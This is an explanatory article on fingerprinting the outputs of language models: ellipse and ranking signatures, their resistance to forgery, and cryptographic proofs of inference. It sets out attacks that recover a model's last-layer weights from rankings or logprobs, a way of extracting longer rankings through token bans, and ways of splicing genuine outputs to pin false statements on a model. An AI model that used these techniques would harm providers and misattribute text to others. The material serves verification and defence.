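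For a larger model, Finlayson and colleagues tested one ranking from Olmo 3 8B against Olmo 3 8B Instruct, a further-trained version of the same model. Both have a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096. The boundary was 2,481, or about 2.5% of the vocabulary. Each feasibility test took two to three minutes with a commercial solver, and the whole search took about half an hour. This is fast enough for an investigation but too slow to check every token of a long answer. A single ranking also gives little evidence of how much the boundary varies between steps.

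These experiments used open-weight models, and a commercial server may be less exact. Rounding in the final multiplication could affect the result, though fluctuations in the hidden state would not, because the test accepts any h. Some servers calculate logits in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, which would give many tokens the same logit. Their order would then be arbitrary, and a full ranking from the genuine model could fail the test. Shorter rankings may be less affected, because h can be adjusted to fit small errors, but a verifier would need to confirm this on a reference copy before accusing anyone.

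### How rankings reveal the last layer

An outsider can recover the subspace of W from exact logprobs. Finlayson and colleagues show that many full token rankings reveal approximately the same subspace, so hiding the logprobs does not protect it if the full rankings are still available.

For example, the small matrix used to explain the ellipse produced logits of the form (h_1, h_2, −h_1, −h_2), so the first and third always added up to zero, as did the second and fourth. One of its outputs was (0.6, 0.8, −0.6, −0.8). Suppose an attacker sees only the ranks of these tokens, which are 2, 1, 3 and 4. Subtracting the average rank of 2.5 gives (−0.5, −1.5, 0.5, 1.5), in which the same pairs add up to zero. This holds for every other ranking the matrix can produce, so the attacker can discover both equations from rankings alone.

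In a real model the ranks do not satisfy the equations exactly, so the attacker relies on correlations over many prompts. If "Paris" and "Lyon" tend to rise and fall together in the rankings, their logits probably do too, which means that their rows in W point in similar directions. The attacker measures Spearman correlation, which uses only ranks, and wants Pearson correlation, which uses the logits themselves. If the logits follow a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution, a classical formula converts a Spearman correlation ρ_S into a Pearson correlation ρ:

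ρ = 2 sin(πρ_S / 6)

A Spearman correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.518, and one of 0.1 becomes 0.105. Strictly, the formula applies when each token's logits are ranked across prompts, but the attacker sees the token's rank among the other tokens at each step. With a large vocabulary and similarly distributed logits, the two rankings should be close.

The correlations between all pairs of tokens form a v-by-v table. The logits come from only d numbers, so the table has only d independent columns. These columns span the same subspace as W if the logits of every token vary by the same amount from prompt to prompt.

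That condition matters because correlations don't depend on scale. Suppose the first row of the small matrix were (2, 0) instead of (1, 0). The logits would be (2h_1, h_2, −h_1, −h_2), so the first would always be minus twice the third. Their correlation would still be −1, and the attacker would wrongly conclude that the two logits add up to zero.

Finlayson and colleagues prove that the subspace can be recovered from an unlimited number of rankings if the hidden states are Gaussian and all the logits have equal variance. When they checked these assumptions on real hidden states, the distribution was only roughly Gaussian and differed noticeably from random Gaussian samples. The equal-variance assumption was much more accurate. Across 66,000 hidden states, most tokens' logits had similar standard deviations, apart from a small group that varied less.

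Computing the full table of correlations would be slow for a large vocabulary. For Llama 3 8B it would have about 16 billion entries. The attacker can avoid this if most pairs of tokens are only weakly correlated, because the conversion formula is then almost a simple multiplication, which doesn't affect the subspace. The method becomes:

1. Collect n full rankings and write each as a list of v ranks, one per token.
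2. Subtract the average rank, (v + 1)/2, from every entry.
3. Stack the lists into a matrix and find the drop in its singular values, as Carlini and colleagues did with logits, to get the hidden size d.
4. Keep the d directions in which the rankings vary most as an estimate of the subspace of W.

Finlayson and colleagues tried the attack on Pythia 70M, first with rankings from artificial Gaussian hidden states and then from real text. They measured the angles between the recovered and true directions, and the share of W left unexplained after the best linear adjustment. The attack worked fairly well in both cases and improved with more rankings. The gap after the d-th singular value was large enough to reveal the hidden size. With long enough rankings, the recovered matrix was closer to W than the last layer of the Pythia model trained on text with duplicates was.

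### Why the recovered matrix fails the signature test

An approximate copy of W is not enough to imitate the signature. Finlayson and colleagues tested the rankings from their best estimate of W against the real matrix. The two sets of feasible rankings hardly overlapped, and the feasibility boundary for random rankings was between 360 and 390. On this measure, the stolen estimate was about as far from the target as the model trained on text with duplicates, and further than the final checkpoint of the target's own training run.

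This follows from the sensitivity described above. Changes of about one ten-thousandth in the weights made every full ranking infeasible, and the errors in the recovered matrix were much larger.

More data would reduce the error only slowly, because sampling errors usually shrink with the square root of the number of samples. Each additional correct digit therefore takes about 100 times as many rankings. Finlayson and colleagues judge from the trend in their results that bringing the error close to zero would take an exponential number of rankings, if it is possible at all. Real hidden states are also not exactly Gaussian, and more data can't remove the error this causes. An attacker could try to construct a matrix that fits the rankings exactly instead of estimating one from correlations, but Finlayson and colleagues prove that this is computationally hard in general.

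The leak is still a drawback for the provider because it reveals the model's hidden size and roughly which tokens the model treats alike.

### How long a ranking can safely be

Shorter rankings leak less because the attacker knows the positions of only the top k tokens and has to give all the others the same rank. Finlayson and colleagues repeated the attack on Pythia 70M with different values of k, using the Pythia model trained on text with duplicates for comparison. Below about k = 16,000, the comparison model's last layer was closer to the target's than the stolen matrix was. From about k = 370, at least half the target's rankings were infeasible for the comparison model. They conclude that a provider could identify its model without exposing the weights by returning between about 370 and 16,000 tokens.

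The lower limit on k depends on how many rankings the verifier has. At k = 370, a single ranking has about an even chance of ruling out the related model. If the chances were independent from step to step, ten rankings would rule it out more than 99.9% of the time. A verifier with only one ranking, or one who must exclude a closer relative such as the next checkpoint, needs a larger k.

The upper limit is less convincing as a safety threshold. It marks the point at which the stolen matrix becomes as accurate as the last layer of a closely related model that anyone can download. A private model has no such public relative, so even a less accurate copy could give an attacker new information. The limit also applies only to this attack. An attacker who chose prompts that brought different tokens into the top k, or who found a better way to handle the missing ranks, might recover more from shorter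 rankings.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest a more cautious rule: set k equal to the hidden size d, which is 512 for Pythia 70M, far below 16,000. In their experiments, only a nearly identical last layer of the same width had a boundary above d, so the rule also leaves a wide margin for identification. On Olmo 3 8B, the matrix recovered at k = 4,096 was still less similar to the target than the comparison model's last layer was. However, a provider that follows the rule makes its model's hidden size public.

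### What providers return today

Commercial APIs return far fewer tokens than this. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) gives a maximum of five top tokens per step. OpenAI's current reference page, *Create a model response*, lists a maximum of 20 and states that the API may return fewer. LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, documents a range of 1 to 20 for the corresponding setting in Google's API.

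| Length of ranking (k) | Significance |
|---|---|
| 20 | The most that OpenAI and Google return |
| About 370 | Half of Pythia 70M's rankings rule out a model trained on similar text |
| 512 | Suggested limit for Pythia 70M |
| 2,481 | One Olmo 3 8B ranking rules out the Instruct version |
| 4,096 | Suggested limit for Olmo 3 8B |
| About 16,000 | The attack on Pythia 70M recovers a matrix as accurate as that of the related model |

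A top-20 ranking is too short to serve as a signature. The ranking would have to be 18 times as long for Pythia 70M and more than 120 times as long for the Olmo comparison. Most other large models could probably produce the same 20 tokens in the same order. The 20 tokens and their logprobs can still be used for the statistical comparisons described earlier.

The most expensive models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, return no ranking, not even of the top 20 tokens. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* confirms that requests must leave out the settings for logprobs and top tokens unless reasoning is switched off, which is impossible for these two models.

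Returning longer rankings would be technically simple but would make responses much larger. For a vocabulary of 100,352, each token number takes 17 bits, so a ranking of 4,096 tokens takes about 9 kilobytes. The rankings for a 500-token answer would take more than 4 megabytes. A provider could reduce the size by returning rankings for only a few steps, since a single ranking can exclude most other models if it is long enough.

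Finlayson and colleagues point out that an API can reveal more of the ranking than it returns if it lets users ban chosen tokens. When the top token is banned, the model outputs the best token still allowed, so repeated requests can reveal the order one token at a time. A verifier could use this to get a long enough ranking from a provider that returns only text, although it would take thousands of requests for one generation step. An attacker could collect rankings for the recovery attack the same way, so a provider that adopted the k = d rule would also have to limit how many tokens a user can ban.

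## Why ranking signatures are hard to forge, and what the proof leaves open

An approximate copy of the last layer fails the ranking test, so a forger would need a matrix that fits the target's rankings exactly. Given n full rankings from a model with v tokens and hidden size d, the forgery problem is to find a v × d matrix that makes all n rankings feasible. Finlayson and colleagues prove that no fast method can solve every case of this problem unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. On this basis, they call the ranking signature the first known unforgeable signature of a language model.

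The verifier's task is much easier, because the verifier knows W and has to find only h. The forger knows neither the rows of W nor the hidden states. With two columns, the condition for token a to rank above token b is

(a_1 − b_1) h_1 + (a_2 − b_2) h_2 > 0

and all six quantities are unknown. If somebody told the forger every hidden state, linear programming would find the matrix. Finding both at once means solving inequalities in which unknowns multiply each other, which is a different kind of problem.

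### Classes of difficulty

Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every yes answer has a proof that a fast method can check. For example, it may be hard to find out whether a school can have a timetable without clashes, but it is easy to check a proposed timetable. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, which they write as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. The class PSPACE consists of the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, such as Sokoban puzzles. It contains all of NP and probably much more.

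Problems about real numbers often fall between NP and PSPACE. The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether any real numbers satisfy a given list of polynomial equations and inequalities. For x² + y² ≤ 1 and y² ≥ 2x² − 1, the answer is yes, because x = 0 and y = 0 satisfy both. The class ∃R (read "exists R") contains every problem that a computer can quickly translate into this form. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) explains how ∃R relates to NP and PSPACE. It contains NP, because an equation such as x(1 − x) = 0 forces x to be 0 or 1, which can stand for false or true. John Canny showed in 1988 that ∃R lies within PSPACE. Nobody has proved that the three classes differ, although most researchers expect them to.

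A problem in ∃R may lie outside NP because the natural proof of a yes answer is the solution itself, and the numbers in it can be too long to write down. The equations x_1 = 2, x_2 = x_1², x_3 = x_2² and so on are short, but after 40 squarings the last number has about a trillion binary digits.

The forgery problem is in ∃R because its conditions are polynomial inequalities. Finlayson and colleagues show that it is also ∃R-hard, so a fast way to solve it would give a fast way to solve every problem in ∃R, including all of NP.

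### Turning a direction past points in the plane

The proof uses a last layer with only two columns. Each token's row is then a point in the plane, and its logit depends on how far the point lies in the direction of h. Put tokens 1, 2 and 3 at (2, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). As h turns anticlockwise through half a circle, the ranking changes three times:

| Hidden state h | Logits of tokens 1, 2 and 3 | Ranking |
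|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2, 1, 0 | 123 |
| (1, 2) | 4, 1, 2 | 132 |
| (−1, 2) | 0, −1, 2 | 312 |
| (−1, 0) | −2, −1, 0 | 321 |

Tokens 2 and 3 swap first, then 1 and 3, then 1 and 2. The same swaps repeat during the next half-turn and produce the reversed rankings.

Mathematicians call such a list an allowable sequence. It begins with one ranking, ends with the reverse of that ranking, and reverses each pair of elements exactly once along the way. In a simple allowable sequence, every step swaps just two neighbours. The definition does not involve points, but Perrin conjectured in 1882 that every allowable sequence comes from some set of points, according to *A universality theorem for allowable sequences with applications* (Hoffmann and Merckx, 2018).

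Jacob Goodman and Richard Pollack disproved the conjecture in 1980 with a sequence of five elements, the "bad pentagon". With suitable labels, it reads

12345, 12354, 13254, 31254, 31524, 31542, 35142, 53142, 53412, 53421, 54321

Each step swaps two neighbours, and the ten steps reverse each of the ten pairs once, so the sequence is allowable. To see why no points can produce it, consider the second step, from 12354 to 13254. At the moment when tokens 2 and 3 swap, their logits are equal, so h is at right angles to the line through their points. Tokens 5 and 4 both rank lower, with 4 last, so point 4 is farther from this line than point 5. Triangles 234 and 235 share the side between points 2 and 3, so triangle 234 has the larger area. Four other steps give similar comparisons:

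| Step | Tokens that swap | Farther from their line | Larger triangle | Smaller triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12354 to 13254 | 2 and 3 | 4 rather than 5 | 234 | 235 |
| 31254 to 31524 | 2 and 5 | 3 rather than 1 | 235 | 125 |
| 31542 to 35142 | 1 and 5 | 2 rather than 4 | 125 | 145 |
| 53142 to 53412 | 1 and 4 | 5 rather than 3 | 145 | 134 |
| 53421 to 54321 | 3 and 4 | 1 rather than 2 | 134 | 234 |

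Triangle 234 would have to be larger than itself, which is impossible. These five triangles all have the same area in a regular pentagon, so it comes close to producing the sequence.

### From sequences to forgery

For five elements, a short argument is enough to decide whether points can realise a sequence. Hoffmann and Merckx prove that deciding this for simple allowable sequences in general is ∃R-complete, so no fast method works for all of them unless one exists for every problem in ∃R.

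Their proof turns any list of polynomial conditions into an allowable sequence. It first breaks the conditions into single additions and multiplications, such as x + y = z and x · y = z. Each variable becomes a point on a fixed line. For each addition or multiplication, the proof adds a few points, and the lines through them force the point for z to lie at the sum or product of the other two. The resulting sequence records only the order in which pairs swap, but some set of points realises it if and only if the original conditions have a solution. The last step removes exact coincidences, such as three points on one line, by replacing single points with small clusters of four.

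A fast forger could decide whether a sequence is realisable. Suppose we give the forger the rankings in an allowable sequence of v elements and ask for a v-by-2 matrix that makes them all feasible. If points realise the sequence, their coordinates form such a matrix, so the forger must return one. Conversely, the rows of any such matrix are points that realise the sequence. With five tokens, for example, a two-column matrix has at most 20 feasible rankings. The 11 rankings in the sequence and the reversals of the middle nine account for all 20, so turning h must produce exactly these rankings, in the order of the sequence.

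The forger may also return a matrix that does not work, or nothing at all. Linear programming can check a returned matrix against every ranking. If the forger does not produce a valid matrix within its guaranteed running time, the sequence is not realisable. A forger that was fast on every input would therefore solve the problem of Hoffmann and Merckx, and with it every problem in ∃R.

### An attempt to fit a small matrix

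Finlayson and colleagues also tried to forge a small signature. They took rankings from a random matrix with 128 rows and 64 columns and searched for another matrix of the same size that made them feasible. With more than 50 rankings, the search generally failed. With 48, it succeeded in three of five attempts. They then tested 2,000 further rankings from the original matrix on a fitted one, and none was feasible.

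A matrix of this size can fit any 64 rankings, so the failures just above 50 are evidence of a weak search method rather than a hard problem. The forger can use one column for each ranking and fill it with any numbers in the right order. For the ranking 312, for example, the column would give token 3 the number 3, token 1 the number 2 and token 2 the number 1. A hidden state with a 1 in that column's position and zeros elsewhere then reproduces the ranking. A computer could build the whole matrix in well under a second.

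This trick stops working soon after 64 rankings. Peters (2016), in *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences*, studies the election version of the problem, where rankings depend on distance. He cites a result by Bogomolnaia and Laslier that n rankings always fit in n dimensions, while some collections of n rankings need at least n − 1. Some sets of 66 rankings therefore cannot fit in 64 dimensions. Rankings from a real matrix always fit, however many there are, but beyond this point the forger has to find the structure that makes them fit. An experiment on the difficulty of forgery would have to start there, with more than 4,096 rankings for a model with a hidden size of 4,096.

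The failure on the 2,000 further rankings is also unsurprising. The 48 rankings supply 6,096 inequalities, while the forger can choose 11,264 numbers, so many unrelated matrices fit. An unrelated random matrix of this size would accept fewer than one ranking in 10¹⁹. Still, the failure shows that fitting a sample is not enough to fake a leak, because the matrix must also accept the rankings that verifiers later collect from the real model. A more promising attack might start from the approximate matrix that the correlation method recovers and adjust it until it fits the rankings exactly.

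### Hard cases and typical cases

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it rules out a fast method that succeeds on every list of rankings, but not one that succeeds on lists from real models and fails on a few contrived ones. The lists in the proof encode arbitrary systems of equations, whereas a trained last layer reflects which words tend to occur in similar contexts. The theorem does not establish whether this regularity could help a forger.

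The hard cases in the proof have only two columns, while real models have thousands, but this difference is probably not the proof's main weakness. Peters proves that the distance version is ∃R-complete for every fixed number of dimensions from two up, so adding dimensions does not by itself make the worst cases easy.

The length of the rankings may matter more. The proof uses full rankings, but Finlayson and colleagues advise providers to return only the top d tokens. For the two-column matrices in the proof, that would be two tokens, and the theorem does not show how hard forgery is when the forger sees and has to match only two tokens per ranking. Shorter rankings also tolerate larger errors. If only the top d tokens were compared (k = d), the copy of Pythia's last layer from one training step later would have passed the test.

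∃ℝ-hard problems can be manageable in practice. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) proves that deciding whether a small two-layer network can fit a set of data exactly is ∃ℝ-complete, even with only two inputs and two outputs. Yet developers routinely train far larger networks using gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error and has no general guarantee of success.

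The comparison with training somewhat understates how hard a ranking signature is to forge. Training works partly because it doesn't require a perfect fit, whereas full rankings reveal even tiny errors in the weights. Bertschinger and colleagues add that ∃R-completeness has historically been a strong sign that even approximate solutions are hard to find in practice.

A forger might settle for a matrix that accepts most of the rankings. *Probabilistically checkable proofs for the Existential Theory of the Reals* (Stade, 2026) studies a similar-looking task, which is to satisfy as many constraints in a list as possible. Each constraint has the form x = 1, xy = 1 or x + y = z, and every variable lies between ½ and 2. Stade proves that even getting within a certain fixed percentage of the maximum is ∃R-hard. However, the proof does not deal with rankings and again concerns the worst case.

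*Approximating the Existential Theory of the Reals* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2018) studies a relaxed problem in which every constraint may fail by a small amount. If the variables can be any real numbers, the relaxed problem is no easier than the original. If the variables must stay within a bounded region, as the weights of a real model do, the paper gives approximation methods for some kinds of constraint that are only a little slower than polynomial. It is unclear whether the constraints in the forgery problem are of these kinds.

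### The hardness that cryptography needs

Cryptographers need problems that are hard in typical cases, because a scheme that is hard to break for only a few keys is useless. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) explains that tasks such as encryption and electronic signatures are impossible without one-way functions. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no fast method can undo it for more than a tiny fraction of random inputs. Multiplying two large random primes is the usual candidate, since nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product.

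Computing rankings from a model's last layer is easy. For the ranking signature to be secure, working back from the rankings to a matrix with the same signature would have to be hard for nearly every model that a developer might train. The forgery problem could be NP-hard even if an attack succeeded quickly on 30% of models and ran forever on the rest. In that case, a provider could not rely on the signature without knowing which group its model belonged to.

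Worst-case hardness is not known to imply hardness of this kind. Bogdanov and Trevisan call it a long-standing open question whether P ≠ NP implies that one-way functions exist, and they review results showing that some natural ways of proving it cannot work. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that ∃R-hardness is "not known to be cryptographically secure" and that, as far as they are aware, nobody knows how hard ∃R problems are on average.

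### Weights with a limited number of digits

The theorem also allows matrices whose entries have any number of digits. The order type of a set of points in the plane records, for every three of them, whether they run clockwise or anticlockwise. *Smoothed Analysis of Order Types* (van der Hoog, Miltzow and van Schaik, 2019) describes sets of n points for which the smallest grid that can hold the same order type has a side of at least 2^(2^(cn)), where c is a constant, so the coordinates need exponentially many digits.

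An allowable sequence determines the order type, so any matrix that fits the rankings from such a set of points needs equally long entries. A forger could not write the matrix down in a reasonable time. Peters shows the same for the distance version, where no fast method can output a solution in every case that has one. Unlike an argument from NP-hardness, this one holds whether or not P ≠ NP, but it depends on numbers that no real model could store.

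Real models store each weight in a small number of bits. At 16 bits per weight, the last layer of Llama 3 8B takes about one gigabyte. If the forgery problem allowed only matrices with a fixed, modest number of bits per weight, a matrix that worked would be a short proof of a yes answer, and linear programming could check it one ranking at a time. The finite-precision problem is therefore in NP. This is an inference from the definition of NP, and Finlayson and colleagues do not state it.

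NP includes many problems with no known fast method, so the finite-precision problem could still be hard. But the theorem no longer applies directly, and the problem cannot be ∃R-hard unless NP and ∃R are the same class. It may still be NP-hard, but that would need its own proof, because limiting the number of digits rules out every solution in some cases.

Typical arrangements of points seem to need few digits. According to van der Hoog and colleagues, with high probability, a grid with a side slightly larger than n³ is enough for n random points. For 1,000 points, that is about 30 binary digits per coordinate. They also take the worst possible arrangement and move every point by a random distance of up to δ. With high probability, a grid 1/δ times larger is then enough.

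Erickson, van der Hoog and Miltzow (2019), in *Smoothing the gap between NP and ∃ℝ*, prove similar results for a wide range of ∃ℝ-complete problems and conclude that the inputs separating NP from ∃ℝ are "contrived". Finlayson and colleagues cite this work as evidence that ∃ℝ problems are hard, but it suggests that any difficulty beyond NP arises only on unusual inputs. It does not show that typical cases are easy, because a solution with few digits can still take a long time to find. The figures for points in the plane also do not carry over directly to last layers with thousands of columns.

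### Attackers outside the theorem

The theorem applies to an attacker who has only rankings and wants a working set of parameters. An attacker with exact logprobs does not need to solve the forgery problem, because the attack described earlier recovers W up to an unknown matrix G, and G does not affect the set of feasible rankings. Rounded logprobs would give a less accurate matrix, which might fail on full rankings.

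An attacker with the leaked weights can copy the last layer, and so can a verifier, who needs those weights to test a ranking. The provider therefore has to withhold precise logprobs and choose its verifiers carefully.

The theorem also doesn't cover forged outputs, and replaying an old ranking may be enough to forge one. Elsewhere, "unforgeable" often refers to outputs. For example, *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) uses the word for watermarks where an adversary cannot craft a text that the detector wrongly attributes to the model. Nobody has proved that the ranking signature is unforgeable in this sense.

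Finlayson and colleagues qualify their claim in the abstract, calling the signature "(polynomially) unforgeable". They are less careful when they say their approximate copies inevitably failed because forgery is ∃R-hard. That hardness result concerns the worst case, so it cannot guarantee failure for a particular model. Their finding that small errors in the weights easily change the signature explains the failure more directly.

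The ranking signature still has an advantage over the ellipse. An attacker with enough accurate logprobs can recover the ellipse in polynomial time, but nobody appears to have published a comparable method for recovering an exact ranking signature from rankings alone. However, nobody appears to have published an independent attempt to find one either, and the only reported attempt at an exact fit used a matrix with 128 tokens.

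## What a valid signature proves about a single answer

Even if nobody could forge a signature, a valid one would identify only the last part of the model. The ellipse test depends on the unembedding matrix W and the two normalisation vectors γ and β, and the ranking test depends on W alone. Neither test depends on the earlier layers, which compute the hidden state and hold most of the weights. In Llama 3 8B, W has about 525 million weights, or 7% of the total. In Llama 3 70B, the share is about 1.5%.

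### The layers that the tests do not cover

Under these definitions, any model with the same last layers would pass, whatever its other layers computed. In the example about the capital of France, the hidden state (2, 1) makes "Paris" the most likely token. Suppose a provider replaced the earlier layers with cheaper ones that computed (−1, 2) instead. The logits for "Paris", "the", "Lyon" and "blue" would be 1, −1, 2 and −10, so the model would most often answer "Lyon". This ranking is feasible because a hidden state produces it. Both hidden states have length √5, so if the real model's hidden states all have this length, the new output also lies on the real model's ellipse.

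Fine-tuning that leaves the last layers frozen would also preserve both signatures, as would removing some middle layers to save money. This matters most when the suspect is the developer, who has the last layers. A valid signature is better evidence against substitution by a reseller of a private model, who usually doesn't have those layers.

Finlayson and colleagues sometimes describe the ranking signature more broadly than their definition allows. In their ranking paper, they write that "any changes to the model weights" completely change the signature, but a change that leaves W alone doesn't affect which rankings are feasible. They also conclude that if a private model's rankings are feasible for a supposedly leaked file, the leaker must have the true weights. The test supports this only for the last layer, because someone who had recovered W from exact logprobs could attach invented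 layers to it and the file would still pass. A verifier who has the whole file can check the other layers by running the file on the same prompts and comparing its rankings with the API's.

### The ellipse as a shared secret key

The ellipse paper proposes using the signature to settle disputes over who produced an answer. The proposal is based on the message authentication code (MAC), a standard tool in cryptography. The sender and the recipient share a secret key. The sender computes a short tag from the key and the message, for example by hashing them together, and sends it with the message. The recipient repeats the calculation, and if the tags match, somebody with the key sent exactly this message.

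| | Ordinary MAC | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key | A random number | W, γ and β |
| Message | Any text, including a whole answer | The logprobs from one generation step |
| Tag | A number computed from the key and message | The position of the logprobs on the ellipse |

Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that a message authentication code (MAC) would be stronger, since forging an ellipse takes only polynomial time. They prefer the ellipse because models already produce it, whereas providers would have to add a MAC. This advantage is now small, because most providers would have to change their APIs anyway to return enough logprobs.

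Suppose a law requires providers to share their ellipses with a trusted third party. A user sues over harmful medical advice, and the provider denies that its model wrote it. The user has the text and the logprobs for every step. The third party has W, γ and β, but not the rest of the model or the prompt. It checks whether each set of logprobs lies on the provider's ellipse.

If all the recorded outputs lie on the model's ellipse, whoever made the record either had the model's last layers or copied real outputs, so the provider cannot plausibly claim that the user invented the numbers. If they don't, the user may have invented them, but the provider may also have updated the model since. The third party would therefore need a dated ellipse for every version. It would also have to test each ellipse on fresh outputs from the API, because a provider could disown all its answers by depositing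 the wrong ellipse.

The check does not show which word the server drew. The logprobs in the example give "Paris" a probability of 64% and "blue" a probability of 3%, so a user could change the recorded word from one to the other and still have valid logprobs. A long answer full of improbable words would look suspicious, but a single altered word might not.

Keeping the evidence would also be a burden. For Llama 3 8B, the test needs slightly more than 4,096 logprobs per step. Collecting them through an API that returns five per query and accepts a logit bias would take about 1,000 queries per token, which an ordinary user would not have made before the dispute arose. The provider would therefore have to send the logprobs with every answer. At four bytes per logprob, they would add about 8 megabytes to a 500-token answer.

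A shared key also lets the third party produce valid logprobs, so a court would have to trust it not to have done so. Digital signatures avoid this problem because only the signer has the private key, while anyone can check the signature with a public one. A cooperative provider could sign each prompt and answer together, which would prove that the provider sent the answer, but not which model wrote it. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that such a signed receipt is only a statement by the party suspected of cheating.

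### Replaying and splicing genuine outputs

An attacker can also pass the test by presenting an old, genuine output as a new one. This attack, called replay, does not count as output forgery, which requires a new output, but a court would still have to deal with it.

Splicing means assembling genuine outputs into a text the model never wrote. The test checks each generation step separately, so it cannot detect whether the steps belong together. Suppose an attacker wants to attribute the sentence "This drug is safe for infants" to a company's model. They could ask the model to repeat "This", then "drug", and so on, saving the logprobs each time. If each word is a single token, the attacker gets a valid record of the whole sentence from six short answers, without having to recover the ellipse. The same method works with rankings.

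Finlayson and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a database of every output the provider has ever produced, but warn that this could be too expensive at scale. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and two bytes per logprob, the full logprobs for a billion generated tokens would take up about 257 terabytes. A provider could instead store one 32-byte hash of each complete answer and its logprobs, which would take 32 gigabytes for a billion answers. The user would submit the complete answer with its logprobs, and the verifier would look for their hash among the stored ones. A spliced record would fail because its hash would not match that of any single answer.

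The log must leave the provider's control when the provider sends the answer, or the provider could delete an inconvenient entry later. The log should also include the prompt. Otherwise, the attacker could ask the model to repeat the whole sentence about the drug and then hide the request. The logprobs would still be genuine and in the right order, and the answer would still be in the log. But a trusted log with all this information would settle most disputes without the ellipse.

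The other suggested defence uses the logprobs to reconstruct the text that came before them. Researchers have trained models called inverters to do this, which is possible because the probabilities of the next word depend on all the preceding text. In a genuine answer, the logprobs for "infants" should contain traces of "This drug is safe for", but in the spliced version, an inverter might instead reconstruct a request to repeat "infants". The verifier would suspect splicing if the logprobs from the second half of an answer made the first half look unlikely.

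Finlayson and colleagues do not report a test of this defence. An attacker could try to defeat it by giving the model the fabricated sentence so far and telling it which word to write next. The logprobs would then contain traces of the right words, so the inverter would also have to recover the hidden instruction. An inverter that could do this reliably would expose private prompts to the third party.

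### Proofs that cover the whole computation

A proof of inference covers the computation in every layer of the model. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that identifies the weights as a hash identifies a text. For each answer, the provider computes a proof that the committed model produces this answer from this prompt. The verifier can check the proof without the weights. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier also learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals.

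The verifier can do much less work than the provider because many of these systems use a method called sumcheck. Suppose the provider claims that the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 add up to 17. The function

f(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy

takes these four values when x and y are 0 or 1. The provider adds up the terms for each x and sends the result:

g(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = 8 + x

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 17 and picks a random x, such as 10. The provider now has to show that the two-term sum f(10, 0) + f(10, 1) equals g(10), which is 18. One more round reduces the claim to a single value of f, which the verifier checks against a commitment to the original numbers.

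A provider who claimed that the sum was 18 would have to send a false formula, such as 8 + 2x. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a random x almost always exposes the lie. At x = 10, the false formula gives 28 and the true one gives 18, so the provider would have to keep lying until the final check failed. Each round halves the number of terms, so a trillion terms take about 40 rounds. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a prime. They choose the random numbers by hashing the provider's messages, so anyone can check the proof later.

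The computation needed for these proofs has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) reports that the 2024 system zkLLM took 986 seconds for commitments and 803 seconds for the proof on a model with 13 billion parameters. A 2025 compiler took about 2,646 seconds per token on a model with 7 billion parameters. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) reports a proof time of about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor for the much smaller GPT-2. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, with proofs of under 4 kilobytes for each half of a layer, but reports timings only up to a hidden size of 768.

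Two systems published in November 2026 handle much larger models. The table compares them with a measurement of zkLLM from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The hardware and text lengths differ, so the times show only the general trend.

| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 s | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s |
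| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, of which each token uses 17 billion | About 9 s for 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB | 17 s |

Anthropic and several outside collaborators developed FlashProve. Its proving time is an average over batches of 24 requests, and a whole batch takes nearly four minutes. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of 72 to 94 times ordinary serving and notes that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all match.

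The systems also differ in what they prove. According to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the most likely one after the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. Sable checks every token, the random choices between tokens, and where the answer ends. The random choices depend on a number that the client supplies. Sable prevents splicing because its proof covers the whole answer in order and an old proof would not match a client's new number.

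Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. About 20,000 of them would reveal a private model's weights, so Solberg recommends Sable only for open-weight models. FlashProve hides the weights.

Both systems require the provider to serve a modified model, because the proofs need exact integers and ordinary servers use floating-point numbers, whose rounding depends on the order of the calculations. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher. A valid proof therefore shows that the integer version produced the answer, even if the customer was promised the original.

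Song tries to avoid this by checking random parts of the ordinary floating-point calculation and allowing for rounding. If at least half of the computation is wrong, the probability that 105 random checks all miss it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times would succeed with a probability of at most 2⁻⁴¹. But the default settings don't guarantee that the verifier will notice if a provider skips just under half of the computation or replaces just under half of the tokens. Lowering that limit to 10% requires more than six times as many checks. The largest complete demonstration that Song describes in detail used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds, so the method is far from ready for a flagship commercial model.

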